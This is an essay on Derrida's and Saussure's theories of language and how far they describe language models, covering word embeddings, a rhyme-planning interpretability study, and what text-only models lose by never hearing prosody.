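Derrida acknowledges that he is changing the concept of writing. He predicts that the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev, whose formal theory of language he admired, would not have understood why he kept the word "writing". He gives two reasons for keeping it. The first is that arche-writing still has something essential in common with ordinary writing. The second is that the tradition used "writing" to name whatever seemed to threaten living speech, so using the word for the core of speech exposes what the tradition had pushed out. He adds that no choice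 of words like this can be absolutely justified.

This reason is strategic rather than logical, and it could support other names. Hjelmslev quotes two phoneticians, the Zwirners, who observed that gestures accompany speech and can replace parts of it, so "arche-gesture" might have done as well. The main argument doesn't need any such name. We can say that speech shares the features for which people ranked writing second, without any word changing its meaning partway through.

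The claim that "speech is already writing" doesn't imply that a model trained on written text gets everything that speech offers. "Writing" in that claim has the broad sense of arche-writing, whereas the model is trained on spelled words. Derrida's argument doesn't show that the two contain the same information.

### From "no meaning without differences" to "nothing but differences"

Contrasts with other words may be necessary for a word to have meaning without being sufficient. A traffic light, for example, works only if drivers can tell red from green, but its meaning also depends on drivers stopping at red. If everybody ignored the lights, the colours would still differ but would no longer work as traffic signals.

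Derrida builds on Saussure's formula that in language "there are only differences", but gives much less weight to Saussure's qualification that the pairing of signifier and signified is a positive fact. Tallis makes a related criticism in Philosophy Now, arguing that Derrida confuses the signifier, which does depend on its difference from other signifiers, with the whole sign as someone uses it. For Tallis, the sign in use isn't internal to the system of language and refers to something outside it.

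One reply is that Derrida never said "nothing but differences" in the sense that matters. In *Limited Inc* he writes that his concept of text "does not suspend reference" and that différance is itself a kind of reference. This makes his position easier to defend, but then nobody can use him to show that a system of contrasts is enough for reference.

The bolder reply is that we can pick out whatever we add to the differences, whether a thing, a perception or an intention, only by contrast with something else. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that what we pick out consists of contrasts. We make coffee from beans, for example, even though we tell it from tea by comparing the two. A critic of language models can therefore agree with everything Derrida says about difference and still hold that words need contact with the world as well.

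### Do differences need sound?

Jakobson thought linguists could not ignore the substance of language. He and Halle argued that analysts who claim to study pure form still consult the sounds at every step, and that form and substance aren't related as a constant to a variable. Derrida answers that we often need an example to study something that doesn't depend on that example. A geometry teacher needs a chalk triangle on the board, although the theorem isn't about chalk. Jakobson and Halle also complained that letters poorly reproduce the features that distinguish one speech sound from another. Derrida uses this against them, arguing that the less letters resemble sounds, the less reason we have to treat writing as a copy of speech.

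The best argument against Jakobson in the chapter comes from H. J. Uldall, a colleague of Hjelmslev. Uldall wrote in 1938 that if either the stream of air or the stream of ink were part of the language itself, nobody could go from one to the other without changing the language. But someone who reads an English letter aloud is still using English. Uldall knew that the transfer isn't perfect, since spoken accents have no letters of their own and the spaces between printed words have no sound, but the example still shows that English does not consist of sound.

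Derrida also draws on Jakobson's own work. Engineers had at first found continuous speech harder to handle mathematically than written text, with its separate letters. Linguists then analysed speech into a limited set of discrete features, revealing what Jakobson called a "granular structure". Derrida concludes from this that phonology has to give up any sharp distinction between speech and writing. That goes too far, because the pitch and loudness of speech still vary continuously even though linguists can describe its features as discrete units.

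Jakobson is right about the weaker claim that differences need some material, even if it need not be sound. Saussure's chess players can replace a missing knight with a button, but not with an empty square. Derrida grants this when he says that the trace never exists apart from something the senses can perceive. But he insists that difference is the condition of any such material and comes before it "by rights". His argument supports the claim that no sound could count as a *b* without differences, but it doesn't show that difference comes first, because there would be no differences without sounds or marks to differ.

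### Did Derrida read Saussure fairly?

Roy Harris, who translated the *Course* into English in 1983, criticised a series of adaptations of Saussure, including Derrida's, in *Saussure and His Interpreters* (2001). The review *Saussure and the Grounds of Interpretation* describes Harris's terms as sometimes "quite vituperative". Harris knew the students' notebooks well, which gives him an advantage in judging what Saussure taught in Geneva. Derrida could reply that he was examining a book that had shaped a discipline, whoever wrote its sentences, but that wouldn't help him if he misread the book.

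Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, thinks Derrida did put speech first. In *Language Machines* (2025), a book about structuralism and language models, Weatherby discusses Saussure's remark that, historically, the fact of speech always comes first. According to *the third Yes*, an essay on the book, the charge is that Derrida wrongly took this remark as evidence of phonocentrism. On this reading, Saussure was talking about *parole*, individual acts of using language, and meant only that people settle the values of signs by using them, not that speech comes before writing.

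Weatherby is probably right about that sentence, given how Saussure uses *parole* elsewhere. But Derrida has plenty of other evidence in Saussure's chapter on writing, where Saussure calls the bond of sound the "only true bond". That cannot be read as a remark about acts of speaking in general.

Weatherby told his interviewer, Robin Manley, that Saussure's signifier was already "material" enough, and that Derrida and his school stopped paying attention to linguistics and to the concrete history of writing. This hardly fits a chapter in which Derrida argues in detail with Jakobson, Hjelmslev, Uldall and André Martinet. *the third Yes* also defends Derrida with his later work on James Joyce, which shows that he was still interested in how particular signs work. He spends a good part of one essay on two words from *Finnegans Wake*, "he war". In English they suggest making war, and in German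 *war* means "was". A reader who says them aloud has to choose a pronunciation, and so a language, while both readings remain on the page.

The most detailed case against Derrida is Russell Daylight's book *What if Derrida Was Wrong About Saussure?*. Altamirano's review, *Russell Daylight, What if Derrida Was Wrong About Saussure?* (2012), identifies the book's central distinction between phonocentrism, which ranks speech above writing, and logocentrism, the belief in mental experience that needs no language. Saussure was phonocentric but not logocentric, because he thought there were no clear ideas before language. Derrida nevertheless writes that for modern linguistics the signified "has no need of the signifier to be what it is", which is the opposite of what Saussure said.

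Derrida's defence is that the distinction between signifier and signified passed from the Stoics through medieval theology, where the signified was ultimately a thing God had thought. On this view, anyone who keeps the distinction also keeps the possibility of meaning without signs. This defence is weak, because Saussure could inherit a distinction and use it for something else. Altamirano's better defence is that Derrida's argument about speech and writing still applies to Saussure even if he wasn't logocentric, and Derrida himself credits Saussure with preparing the way for that argument in passages that aren't about writing.

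Times Higher Education's *What If Derrida Was Wrong about Saussure?* (2011), another review of Daylight, describes a further objection by Derrida. If differences produce all signs, then difference must exist before any sign does, and Saussure's theory contains a transcendental signified after all. Daylight answers that the conditions of a system can be part of the system, and wants to allow both starting points. Chess again gives him some support, since neither bishops nor the rules for moving them existed before the other. The same objection can be made against différance, which can easily look like a new origin behind all signs. Derrida replies in *Limited Inc* that différance is nothing apart from the particular differences. Saussure could have said the same of his own theory of value, so if this reply is adequate for différance, it is adequate for his theory too.

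## Does a language model work the way Saussure or Derrida said language works?

A language model works as Saussure said language does in one respect. It represents words by their relations to other words, and his theory of value describes such relations well. Derrida's idea that signs defer their meaning is a much poorer description of how a model writes. Several writers also treat the success of language models as evidence that relations between words are enough for meaning, but that is a separate claim and much harder to support.

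### The case for structuralism

In *Language Machines*, Weatherby argues that the structuralists, the linguists and critics who built on Saussure, had the right theory of language about a century ago, and that language models now put it into practice. He says most theories of meaning imagine a "ladder of reference" with things we can touch at the bottom. Because language models write fluently without this ladder, he wants to give up the idea that reference comes first. He accepts that words refer, but he told Manley that the system of signs comes first and that reference is one of the local functions it produces. Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, takes the book's lesson to be that the statistics of how signs relate to signs are enough to build a working model of language.

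Weatherby sees no need for Derrida here, and complains that poststructuralism never produced tools concrete enough for analysing automatic writing. In *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025), Kirschenbaum says Weatherby's argument culminates in a detailed match between Saussure's kind of theory and the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Kirschenbaum also notes that the book's examples are all English or German, a narrow base for a claim about language in general.

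Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, treats the token as the signifier and its embedding as the signified. The code that a computer stores for a letter only replaces one signifier with another, so it brings the machine no closer to a concept. On Vromen's account, an embedding does bring it closer, because it records a token's place among all the others.

Vromen chooses Saussure using two conditions set in advance. A theory of meaning for language models should not rely on reference, because the models have no contact with the world, and it should preferably not rely on minds. These conditions are a sensible way to choose a vocabulary for describing a machine. But because the first condition rules out theories that rely on reference, it's no discovery that the chosen theory fits a machine without access to referents. Anyone who thinks meaning requires reference will reject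 that condition before any comparison with Saussure.

### *Sheep*, *mutton* and *mouton* in numbers

We can put numbers on Saussure's example of *mouton*, the French word for both the animal and its meat. Linguists often measure how strongly a word *w* goes with a context word *c* by their pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding the two together. The bottom is what that probability would be if they had nothing to do with each other. PMI is positive when the words occur together more often than chance predicts, zero when they match chance, and negative when they occur together less often. Suppose a tiny collection of English text contains just these 40 pairs:

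| | near *field* | near *plate* |
|---|---|---|
| *sheep* | 18 | 2 |
| *mutton* | 1 | 19 |

*Sheep* occurs in 20 of the 40 pairs and *field* in 19, so by chance they would occur together in 20 × 19 / 40 = 9.5 pairs on average. They occur together in 18, and log₂(18 / 9.5) is about 0.92. The same calculation gives −2.39 for *sheep* with *plate*, −3.25 for *mutton* with *field*, and 0.86 for *mutton* with *plate*.

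If we merge the two words into one, as French does, *mouton* occurs 19 times near *field* and 21 times near *plate*. Because every pair now contains *mouton*, these are exactly the counts expected by chance, so both values become 0. The text still describes animals in fields and meat on plates, but a reader can no longer tell from the word alone which to expect.

The example also supports Saussure's stronger claim that a word's value depends on the other words in the system. If every use of *sheep* stays the same but people begin to use *mutton* in the same way as *sheep*, 18 times near *field* and twice near *plate*, both values for *sheep* fall to 0.

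The scores for *mouton* are zero because this toy French has no other word, not because *mouton* has no value. If we add *cheval* ("horse"), which appears 19 times near *field* and once near *plate*, *mouton* scores about −0.42 with *field* and 0.52 with *plate*. *Mouton* is now more strongly associated with *plate* because *cheval* rarely appears near that word.

### From counting to prediction

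Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, seemed to work quite differently. It learned embeddings by guessing rather than counting. One common version learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words in a text from random pairs, with *k* random pairs for each real one. It scores each pair by multiplying the two words' vectors together.

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that this is a disguised form of counting. If the vectors are long enough, the best possible score for a pair is its PMI minus log *k*. In the toy text, *sheep* and *field* form 18 real pairs, while random pairing would produce about 9.5. With one random pair for each real one (*k* = 1), the best estimate of the odds that a *sheep*–*field* pair is real is therefore 18 to 9.5. The best score is the logarithm of those odds, 0.92, which equals the PMI because log *k* is zero. In practice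 the vectors are much shorter than an exact match would need, so word2vec learns a compressed version of the table, and the table itself is very close to Saussure's contrasts.

Engineers usually credit the idea behind embeddings to Firth and his slogan about the company a word keeps. Forster (2022), in *Are Large Language Models Operationalizations of Saussurean Structure?*, argues that Saussure describes embeddings better. Firth's slogan is about a word's immediate neighbours, whereas an embedding places a word in a space that the whole vocabulary helps to create. Saussure also distinguished relations between words that appear together in a phrase from relations between words that could replace each other. Word2vec derives the second kind from the first, and Vromen describes the result as a map of how likely words are to replace one another.

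The map is rougher than its most famous example suggests. If we take the vector for *king*, subtract *man* and add *woman*, the nearest word is *queen*. Forster reproduced this result, then tried *bulldog* minus *dog* plus *cat*, which we might expect to give a breed of cat. The nearest word was *cat* itself, followed by junk strings such as *js04bb*.

Word2vec gives *racket* a single vector for both the noise and the tennis senses, whereas a transformer computes a new one for each occurrence. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) explains that the vectors for different occurrences of *racket* at first vary more or less at random, and training gradually makes them consistent enough to improve the model's predictions. In Saussure's theory, a word has its value in the language as a whole. His theory of value has no term for what the word is doing in a particular sentence,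 which a transformer also represents.

### Where the match with Saussure breaks down

Saussure studied *langue*, the system that speakers share. A collection of texts contains only *parole*, what people happened to write, which can differ a good deal from that system. Everyone who knows the word *dog* knows that dogs wag their tails and fetch sticks. Forster found 296 uses of *dog* in the English texts in a collection of novels, but tail-wagging was mentioned near the word only once, and fetching never was. Texts also contain mistakes. A linguist describing English can set aside "could of" as an error for "could have", but a model trained to predict text has to give it some probability, because people write it.

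A model's embedding also depends on which texts it was trained on. *Probability Signature* (2025) reports training several copies of the language model Qwen2.5 on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. The statistics of each part strongly affected which tokens ended up close together in the embedding. If an embedding recorded the system of a language, it should not depend so much on which of that language's texts the model was trained on.

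Weatherby admits in his interview with Manley that models "are not the total distribution" of a language, but says they hold far more of it than anyone could examine before. This is a good answer to the complaint that the sample is small, but a larger sample still consists only of *parole*. As *the third Yes* puts it, Saussure's *langue* is a social fact, whereas a model's knowledge is a statistical product that developers have adjusted. A better defence is that children infer *langue* even though they too have only other people's utterances to learn from, so a model might also infer it, at least approximately. Forster's description of models as an odd combination of *langue* and *parole* seems about right.

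Another difference is that Saussure said a concept's most exact characteristic is being what the others are not, while embeddings use numbers to record how much words differ. Taken literally, Saussure's description would make every word equally different from every other. The row of zeros with a single 1 that represented each word before embeddings fits that description best. Embeddings work because they record the amount of difference, which they get from positive facts about which words people put together.

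I don't think this counts heavily against the comparison, because Saussure also discussed near-synonyms that limit each other, and a word can only be a *near*-synonym if differences come in degrees. Forster even argues that Saussure's theory was quantitative, although Saussure never measured anything. The particular numbers in an embedding are also arbitrary, much as Saussure thought signs were. *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Weatherby's book, points out that only the relations between vectors matter. Two networks that start from different random numbers and learn from the same texts tend to arrive at similar relations, much as people can play the same game of chess with different-looking pieces.

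The most serious difference is that Saussure's signified is a concept in the minds of speakers, while Vromen's second condition excludes minds. Calling an embedding a signified therefore either gives the word a new meaning or assumes that the model has concepts, which is part of the dispute. The pairing is inexact in other ways too, because a token such as *est* isn't a word, and an embedding also records facts about form, such as whether a token tends to follow *the*.

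Saussure's five-franc coin can be compared with other coins and exchanged for bread. An embedding makes the comparison between coins precise. Vromen has to say that the embedding is also the bread, the thing we exchange the token for. But a position among other tokens looks like more information about the exchange rate. Someone could know every exchange rate in the world, and so know a great deal about money, without ever having bought bread.

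### Calculating without interpreting

Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, accepts that models work only with relations between tokens, but denies that this gives them any understanding. She calls them "meaning-blind". She thinks this is the source of their power rather than a defect, and that people have long worked in the same way. For example, a pupil can add up long columns of figures correctly by following rules for writing digits, without thinking about quantities, and a clerk can alphabetize a list of names without knowing who anybody is.

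Krämer describes written language as open to two kinds of processing, like the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Readers interpret words, while a machine calculates with tokens. Readers experience closeness in meaning, which the machine represents as a distance between points. The regularities it uses exist in the text, although no writer put them there on purpose. She suggests that a program could use them to estimate how far Palermo is from Berlin, even if no text gave the distance.

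This explains how a process without interpretation can produce useful text, but the comparison with arithmetic is imperfect. The rules for adding columns work because people who understood numbers designed them so that every step keeps the total correct. A language model instead acquires its rules during training because they improve its predictions, so they don't guarantee truth in the same way.

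The fact that each step is blind also doesn't prove that the whole system is. An accountant understands tax even though no single cell in her brain does. To show that a language model as a whole lacks meaning, Krämer needs a further premise about what interpretation requires. In criticising Gunkel, she supplies one, saying that human beings don't live in a purely textual universe because they have bodies and share surroundings with other bodies. If that is what matters, the models fall short because they are isolated from the world, and it is irrelevant that they calculate.

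### Does a model defer meaning as it writes?

Gunkel calls language models "différance engines", a pun on the Difference Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine. He matches the differing in *différance* with embeddings, in which *dog* gets its significance from its distance to *puppy*, *pet* and *cat*. He matches the deferring with next-token prediction, in which a model produces a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Gunkel concludes that the model never has a fully formed meaning to put into words. Each token is a placeholder whose significance depends on tokens that don't exist yet.

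The part about embeddings adds little to Saussure. The part about deferral is new, and it conflicts with an experiment in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

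The researchers used a method that picks out patterns of activity inside the model and matches them to concepts. Patterns for *rabbit* and *habit* were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether these patterns affected what the model wrote, the researchers changed them. When they suppressed *rabbit*, the model wrote a different line that ended in *habit*. When they added a pattern for *green*, it wrote a sensible line that ended in *green* and didn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word produced a line with that ending 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the middle of the line. When the model planned to end on *rabbit*, it was more likely to write *like*, because a comparison was a good way to lead to that word.

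The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model. But their changes to the model's activity show that the plan was a cause of what it wrote, not just correlated with it. Very short plans are probably common. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the study, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, someone who writes as one of the researchers gives the example of a model answering "An astronomer". To write *An* rather than *A*, the model must already have selected a word that begins with a vowel.

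In these cases a later word determines the earlier ones, so the model isn't simply producing placeholders whose meaning is settled later. Gunkel assumes that because the model outputs one token at a time, all of its internal processing works that way too. People also speak one word at a time, but they often know what they will say later in the sentence.

Gunkel could reply that a single planned rhyme is far from a complete utterance, and that the internal pattern for *rabbit* depends on its relations to other patterns. Both points are fair, and the experiment doesn't reveal a transcendental signified. But with this reply, Gunkel would give up the comparison with next-token prediction. Derrida's deferral isn't about the order in which someone produces words. It applies equally to a poem that has been in print for a century, and would apply to a program that produced a whole couplet at once.

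The way models learn also fits endless deferral poorly. In the first stage of training, each guess has a definite target, the token that comes next. Derrida could reply that this target is only another sign, but that doesn't cover later training, where the target may be to make a piece of software run faster. Vromen explicitly leaves training on human feedback out of the comparison, and Gunkel's account of how models work stops at next-token prediction, so neither fully describes the chatbots people use.

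Vromen finds a different link with Derrida, through iterability, a sign's capacity to work in new contexts without its author. On this view, a word's meaning is a distribution over all its occurrences rather than something fixed. Vromen sees this openness in the different answers a model gives to the same question. Developers control this variety with a setting called temperature, which determines how often the model picks a less likely token. But uncertainty about which word comes next is different from uncertainty about what a word means. With the temperature at zero, a model always picks the most likely token and will normally repeat its answer, but the word *port* is still just as ambiguous.

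Iterability describes something real about transformers, since they can handle a familiar word in a new sentence. But Derrida also held that repeating a sign can change it, and a model's parameters stay the same however often people use it, until its developers train it again. Weatherby mentions this in his interview with Manley, where he compares a model to a slice through a recent state of the language. Saussure likewise separated a fixed system from individual acts of use, and Derrida wanted to break down that separation. So on the narrow question of how the machinery works, Weatherby's description seems better than Gunkel's.

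### What fluent text is evidence for

Weatherby says that nobody can reliably tell a model's writing from a person's, and he takes this as evidence that we have captured language "along its most essential axis". *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) similarly argues that the success of large language models justifies, in hindsight, reducing the content of words to their relations with neighbouring words, though it concedes that this looks implausible at first.

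The success of text-only models refutes the view that a system must perceive the world, or be in contact with the things it describes, to write fluent and relevant prose. Relations between signs, at a large enough scale, are sufficient for that.

A language model can learn to predict text from the relations between words, but this doesn't show that meaning consists of those relations. People made useful tide tables from past records long before anyone could explain tides by gravity. The records contained enough information to predict high water, but tides don't consist of records. A structuralist can answer that words are unlike tides, because a word has no hidden mechanism behind its use. That may be right, but it is the strong version of the distributional hypothesis and needs its own argument, because a model would predict text equally well if use were only good evidence of meaning.

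Even someone who thinks meaning consists of relations may think Weatherby has chosen the wrong ones. The reviewer in *Computation and its Connotations* is an inferentialist, who holds that a word's meaning lies mainly in the inferences it supports. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red!" at red things, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that they aren't green. These inferences are relations between sentences, so a model could in principle learn them from text. But it also learns associations, and the two are mixed together. *Strange* and *queer*, for example, can support nearly the same inferences while suggesting very different things. The reviewer suspects that training models to reason helps to separate inferences from associations. On this view, whether a model gets meaning from a table of PMI values depends on what it does with them.

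In the toy text, *sheep* scores 0.92 with *field* because people saw sheep in fields and wrote about them. A model can learn this number without seeing a field, but the number probably wouldn't be there to learn if the writers' words had never been about sheep. We can't conclude from the fluency of language models that a language could work without reference, because every language they have learned came from people who used it to refer to things.

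## What does a model miss by never hearing speech?

A text-only model misses much of what a voice adds to an utterance, such as which word the speaker stressed or whether a compliment was sarcastic. It misses less about how words sound, because people write many things that depend on sound. Neither loss removes much of what words mean.

### What spelling leaves out

Linguists call the melody and rhythm of speech prosody. It includes pitch, loudness, the length of words and the pauses between them. English spelling records very little of it, even when the point of a sentence depends on it. "I never said she stole it" suggests something different for each word that the speaker stresses:

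| Stressed word | What the speaker suggests |
|---|---|
| *I* | Somebody else said it. |
| *never* | The accusation of having said it is false. |
| *said* | I may have hinted it. |
| *she* | Somebody else stole it. |
| *stole* | She may have borrowed it. |
| *it* | She stole something else. |

*Stole* means the same thing in all six versions. The stress shows which alternative the speaker has in mind, and a reader has to guess this from the surrounding text.

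A rising pitch can turn "you're leaving already" from a remark into a question. A long pause before "yes" may suggest that the speaker would rather say no. The voice also reveals things the speaker may not intend to communicate, such as a cold or a childhood in Glasgow. Some words sound different but are spelled the same, such as the noun and the verb *record*, though readers can usually tell from the grammar which one the writer means.

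Writers use question marks, italics and emoji to restore some of what prosody conveys, and novelists add remarks like "he said drily". A text-only model can learn what prosody does from these clues, without any audio. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record sentences such as "I didn't take your book" with the stress on different words, and asked which of two meanings the actor intended. Human listeners were right 92.6% of the time. Given only a transcript with the stressed words marked, Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model from Meta, was right 73.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o reached 86.2% with the same kind of transcript, although OpenAI had also trained it on audio. Most of the models that received the recording did little better than guessing. So a text-only model can often work out what stress implies if the text marks where it falls.

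### How much prosody adds to the words

Researchers measure the overlap between prosody and words by their mutual information:

MI(P; W) = H(P) − H(P | W)

H(P) is the uncertainty about the prosody before we read the words, and H(P | W) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the average, over all pairs of words and prosody, of PMI, the measure that linked *sheep* to *field*. If it is large, a reader could predict much of the prosody from the words.

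In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023), Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues applied this measure to 585 hours of English audiobooks. They aligned the recordings with the text and measured each word's loudness, length, pitch and prominence, and any pause after it. Then they trained language models to predict these measurements from the text. The words predicted every feature to some extent, and the context improved the predictions. A word alone supplied 0.21 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) about its prominence relative to the three words before it, and adding the surrounding text raised this to 0.48. But even the best models could not predict the prosody completely.

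The overlap between text and speech may well be larger in audiobooks than in conversation, because the narrators had only the text and their own judgement to go on. Some of the unpredictable remainder isn't meaning, since two narrators can read a line differently without disagreeing about what it means.

Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025), in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, used the same kind of recordings but removed the punctuation and varied the amount of context. Predictions of prosody improved with up to three to eight preceding words, depending on the feature, but with only one or two following words. The researchers suggest that prosody helps listeners whose memory of the earlier words is fading. If so, a language model needs that help less, because it can use the earlier text directly.

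Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much speech conveys beyond its words about features such as sarcasm and emotion. They trained some models to classify recordings of single sentences and others to classify the transcripts, then compared the results. One set contained 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, so there was one bit of uncertainty about whether each line was sarcastic. The words reduced this uncertainty by only about 0.02 bits, while the audio reduced it by about 0.22. For ten categories of emotion in podcasts, the audio provided 0.46 bits more than the words.

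After the researchers removed the punctuation, the audio also supplied 0.38 bits more about whether a sentence was a question. But here the words were useful too, because English questions often begin with a word like *what* or put the verb before the subject. The audio supplied about 2.4 times as much information as the words, compared with more than ten times for sarcasm and emotion.

These figures probably exaggerate what a reader loses. The text models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and were given one sentence at a time. "I really love this place!" could be sincere or sarcastic, but a previous line about a cockroach in the soup would show that it was sarcastic. The recordings may also contain other clues, such as laughter. Even with the audio, nearly four fifths of the uncertainty about sarcasm remained.

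Prosody adds much less to what the words already show about grammar. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) studied English audiobooks and about 298,000 sentences from unscripted conversations. On their own, the lengths of words and pauses reduced uncertainty about a sentence's structure by up to 10.2%. They found no evidence that these features added anything once a model was given the words. They compare prosody to an error-correcting code, which adds redundant information to a message so that the receiver can repair damage.

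Two problems weaken that result. Some estimates of the information prosody added were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. This suggests that the models combined the two inputs badly and so could have missed a small contribution from prosody. The study also left out pitch.

In some languages, pitch distinguishes one word from another. The Cantonese syllable *yau* means "paint" with a high rising tone and "again" with a low level one. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares ten languages and finds that text predicts pitch better in tonal languages than in languages like English. Cantonese writes the two words with different characters, and Vietnamese spelling marks tones with accents, so a text-only model still gets these contrasts. Yoruba writers often leave out the tone marks, so the model gets fewer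 of the contrasts from Yoruba text.

A model that receives audio won't necessarily use the prosody. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) tested four audio models on recordings with the same words but different intonation or emotion. It reports that the models often represented the difference correctly internally but didn't use it in their answers. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) describes the same pattern for cues such as speaking rate and voice quality.

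How much a model loses in practice by having only text varies a good deal. In *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual test, replacing recordings with transcripts lowered one model's accuracy by 8.69 percentage points on average. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tests, text-only models did better than their audio counterparts on most of the tasks that allowed a fair comparison, though audio helped with tasks that depended on prosody.

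### How sound gets into text

Much of what people write contains evidence of how words sound. Poets end lines with words that rhyme, and dictionaries spell out pronunciations. The articles in *an hour* and *a house* show that *hour* begins with a vowel sound and *house* with a consonant. Saussure complained that spelling disguises pronunciation, but a model is also trained on misspellings, which can reveal it. People write "could of", for example, because *of* sounds like an unstressed *have*.

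Tokenization makes this evidence harder to use. Because a token's entry number contains no letters, a model can't use the spelling at the end of *night* to find a rhyme. It has to learn from other texts how the token is spelled and pronounced. Token boundaries also often don't match syllable boundaries. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) gives the example of *musical*, which has the syllables *mu-si-cal* but which a tokenizer may split into *mus* and *ical*. The word's seven letters have six possible breaks between them. The syllables break at the second and fourth, and the tokens at the third, so the two divisions differ at three of the six places, a distance of 0.5.

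To see whether such mismatches matter, Liao and Shi used probes, simple programs that predict a property from a model's internal states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe explained about 94% of the variation in syllable counts for words whose tokens matched their syllables, and 79% for words with a clear mismatch. They used another probe to recognise rhymes between words with different spellings, such as *night* and *kite*. Putting slashes between the letters, which forces the tokenizer to separate them, raised the best accuracy for GPT-2 from 66% to 79%. Part of the models' difficulty with sound therefore comes from how engineers split text into tokens.

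In early tests, models answered direct questions about sound with mixed results. Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024), in *PhonologyBench*, found that Claude 3 Sonnet, the best of six models at pronunciation, transcribed 52.7% of common words correctly, while a dedicated program with a pronunciation dictionary scored 62.4%. Claude correctly counted the syllables in 55.3% of sentences, compared with 90% for a human annotator and 23.3% for GPT-4. In rhyming, the best model was about 17% behind people.

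Those models are now old, and their results also depended on how researchers asked the questions. According to *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called *P-CoT* used structured prompts to draw out much of the missing ability. The same paper reports that in *Phun-Bench* (2026), models recalled the pronunciations of Chinese characters correctly but used this knowledge less flexibly than human speakers.

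Rhyme shows the same gap between knowing and using. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) reports that language models that can write rhymed verse were worse at marking the rhymes in existing poems than a fairly simple program built for the task. They sometimes imposed a familiar pattern, such as marking couplets in a ballad where only alternate lines rhyme. The study suggests that the models probably lack any phonetic representation.

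That explanation looks too strong. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) found such a representation in Llama 3.2 1B, an even smaller relative of Llama 3.1. A probe identified the correct speech sounds from the embeddings of about 96% of the single-token words, compared with 42% with random embeddings. To test whether the model used this information, they subtracted the direction for the vowel in *leet* from the embeddings and added the one for the vowel in *let*. The vowel in the model's suggested rhymes tended to change too.

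Similar spelling can't explain all of this. One component of the model promotes tokens that sound like the word to be rhymed, including tokens in other scripts. For *clean*, these included a Hindi token pronounced roughly "een", which shares no letters with the English word. The model also learned, from text alone, an arrangement of vowels partly like the standard phonetic chart, which is based on the position of the tongue. Several vowels were out of place.

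### Models that learn from speech alone

Other models learn from recordings alone, without text or marked word boundaries. In one common method, the model learns to predict hidden stretches of a recording. To build a speech language model, engineers usually convert short slices of sound into numbered units and train the model to predict the next unit, much as a text model predicts the next token.

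Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied how speech models represent sounds across 96 languages. The difference between [d] and [t] is voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Subtracting the model's vector for [t] from its vector for [d] gives a voicing vector, and adding that to the vector for [p] gives [b]. Making the voicing vector longer or shorter produces degrees of voicing in between.

McLaughlin and colleagues found a roughly consistent direction for voicing in their text-trained model too. Text can therefore teach a model that *b* differs from *p* as *d* differs from *t*, but it doesn't supply the continuous range of sounds between each pair. Since Saussure cared about the contrasts, a text-only model gets more of what he thought mattered.

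In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) estimated that as developers use more computing power, speech models improve at grammar and meaning up to a thousand times more slowly than text models.

Models learn more slowly from speech, probably in part because recordings contain so much besides words, including accents and background noise. Writers have already removed most of this and put spaces between the words, so text gives a learning program a partial analysis of speech, which is more useful than a mere copy. The slower learning is also a problem for the view that meaning belongs first to speech, since we might then expect models to learn meaning faster from speech. But children learn to talk from far less speech than these models need, so the training methods may explain the slow progress.

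Developers have since worked around the problem. As Yosha and colleagues describe, most current speech models begin with a trained text model, to which engineers attach a component that turns recordings into vectors. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports a model that receives a transcript and a single embedding for prosody. With roughly 1,000 hours of training audio, it picked up cues such as tone of voice better than the other speech models in the comparison. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of hours on which OpenAI had already trained Whisper, the speech recogniser the system builds on. Still, the result suggests that engineers can add prosody late, to a model that has already learned most of its language from text.

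### Languages without sound

Signed languages show that a full language doesn't need sound. In American Sign Language, the signs for "mother" and "father" use the same open hand with the thumb touching the face, at the chin for "mother" and at the forehead for "father". This is a contrast in Saussure's sense, made by location instead of sound. Signed languages also have their own prosody. Signers of American Sign Language raise their eyebrows to mark a yes-or-no question, where English speakers often raise their pitch.

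Signers still talk face to face, so their languages don't show that written text is enough. Deaf people who read English are a closer comparison, because they have little access to the sounds that its spelling represents. *Morphological awareness and reading skill for deaf and hearing adults* compared two groups of readers. In the subset who took a test of awareness of speech sounds, the hearing readers did significantly better, and they also had larger vocabularies. The two groups nevertheless had nearly equal scores for reading comprehension, averaging 36.98 for the deaf readers and 37.95 for the hearing ones.

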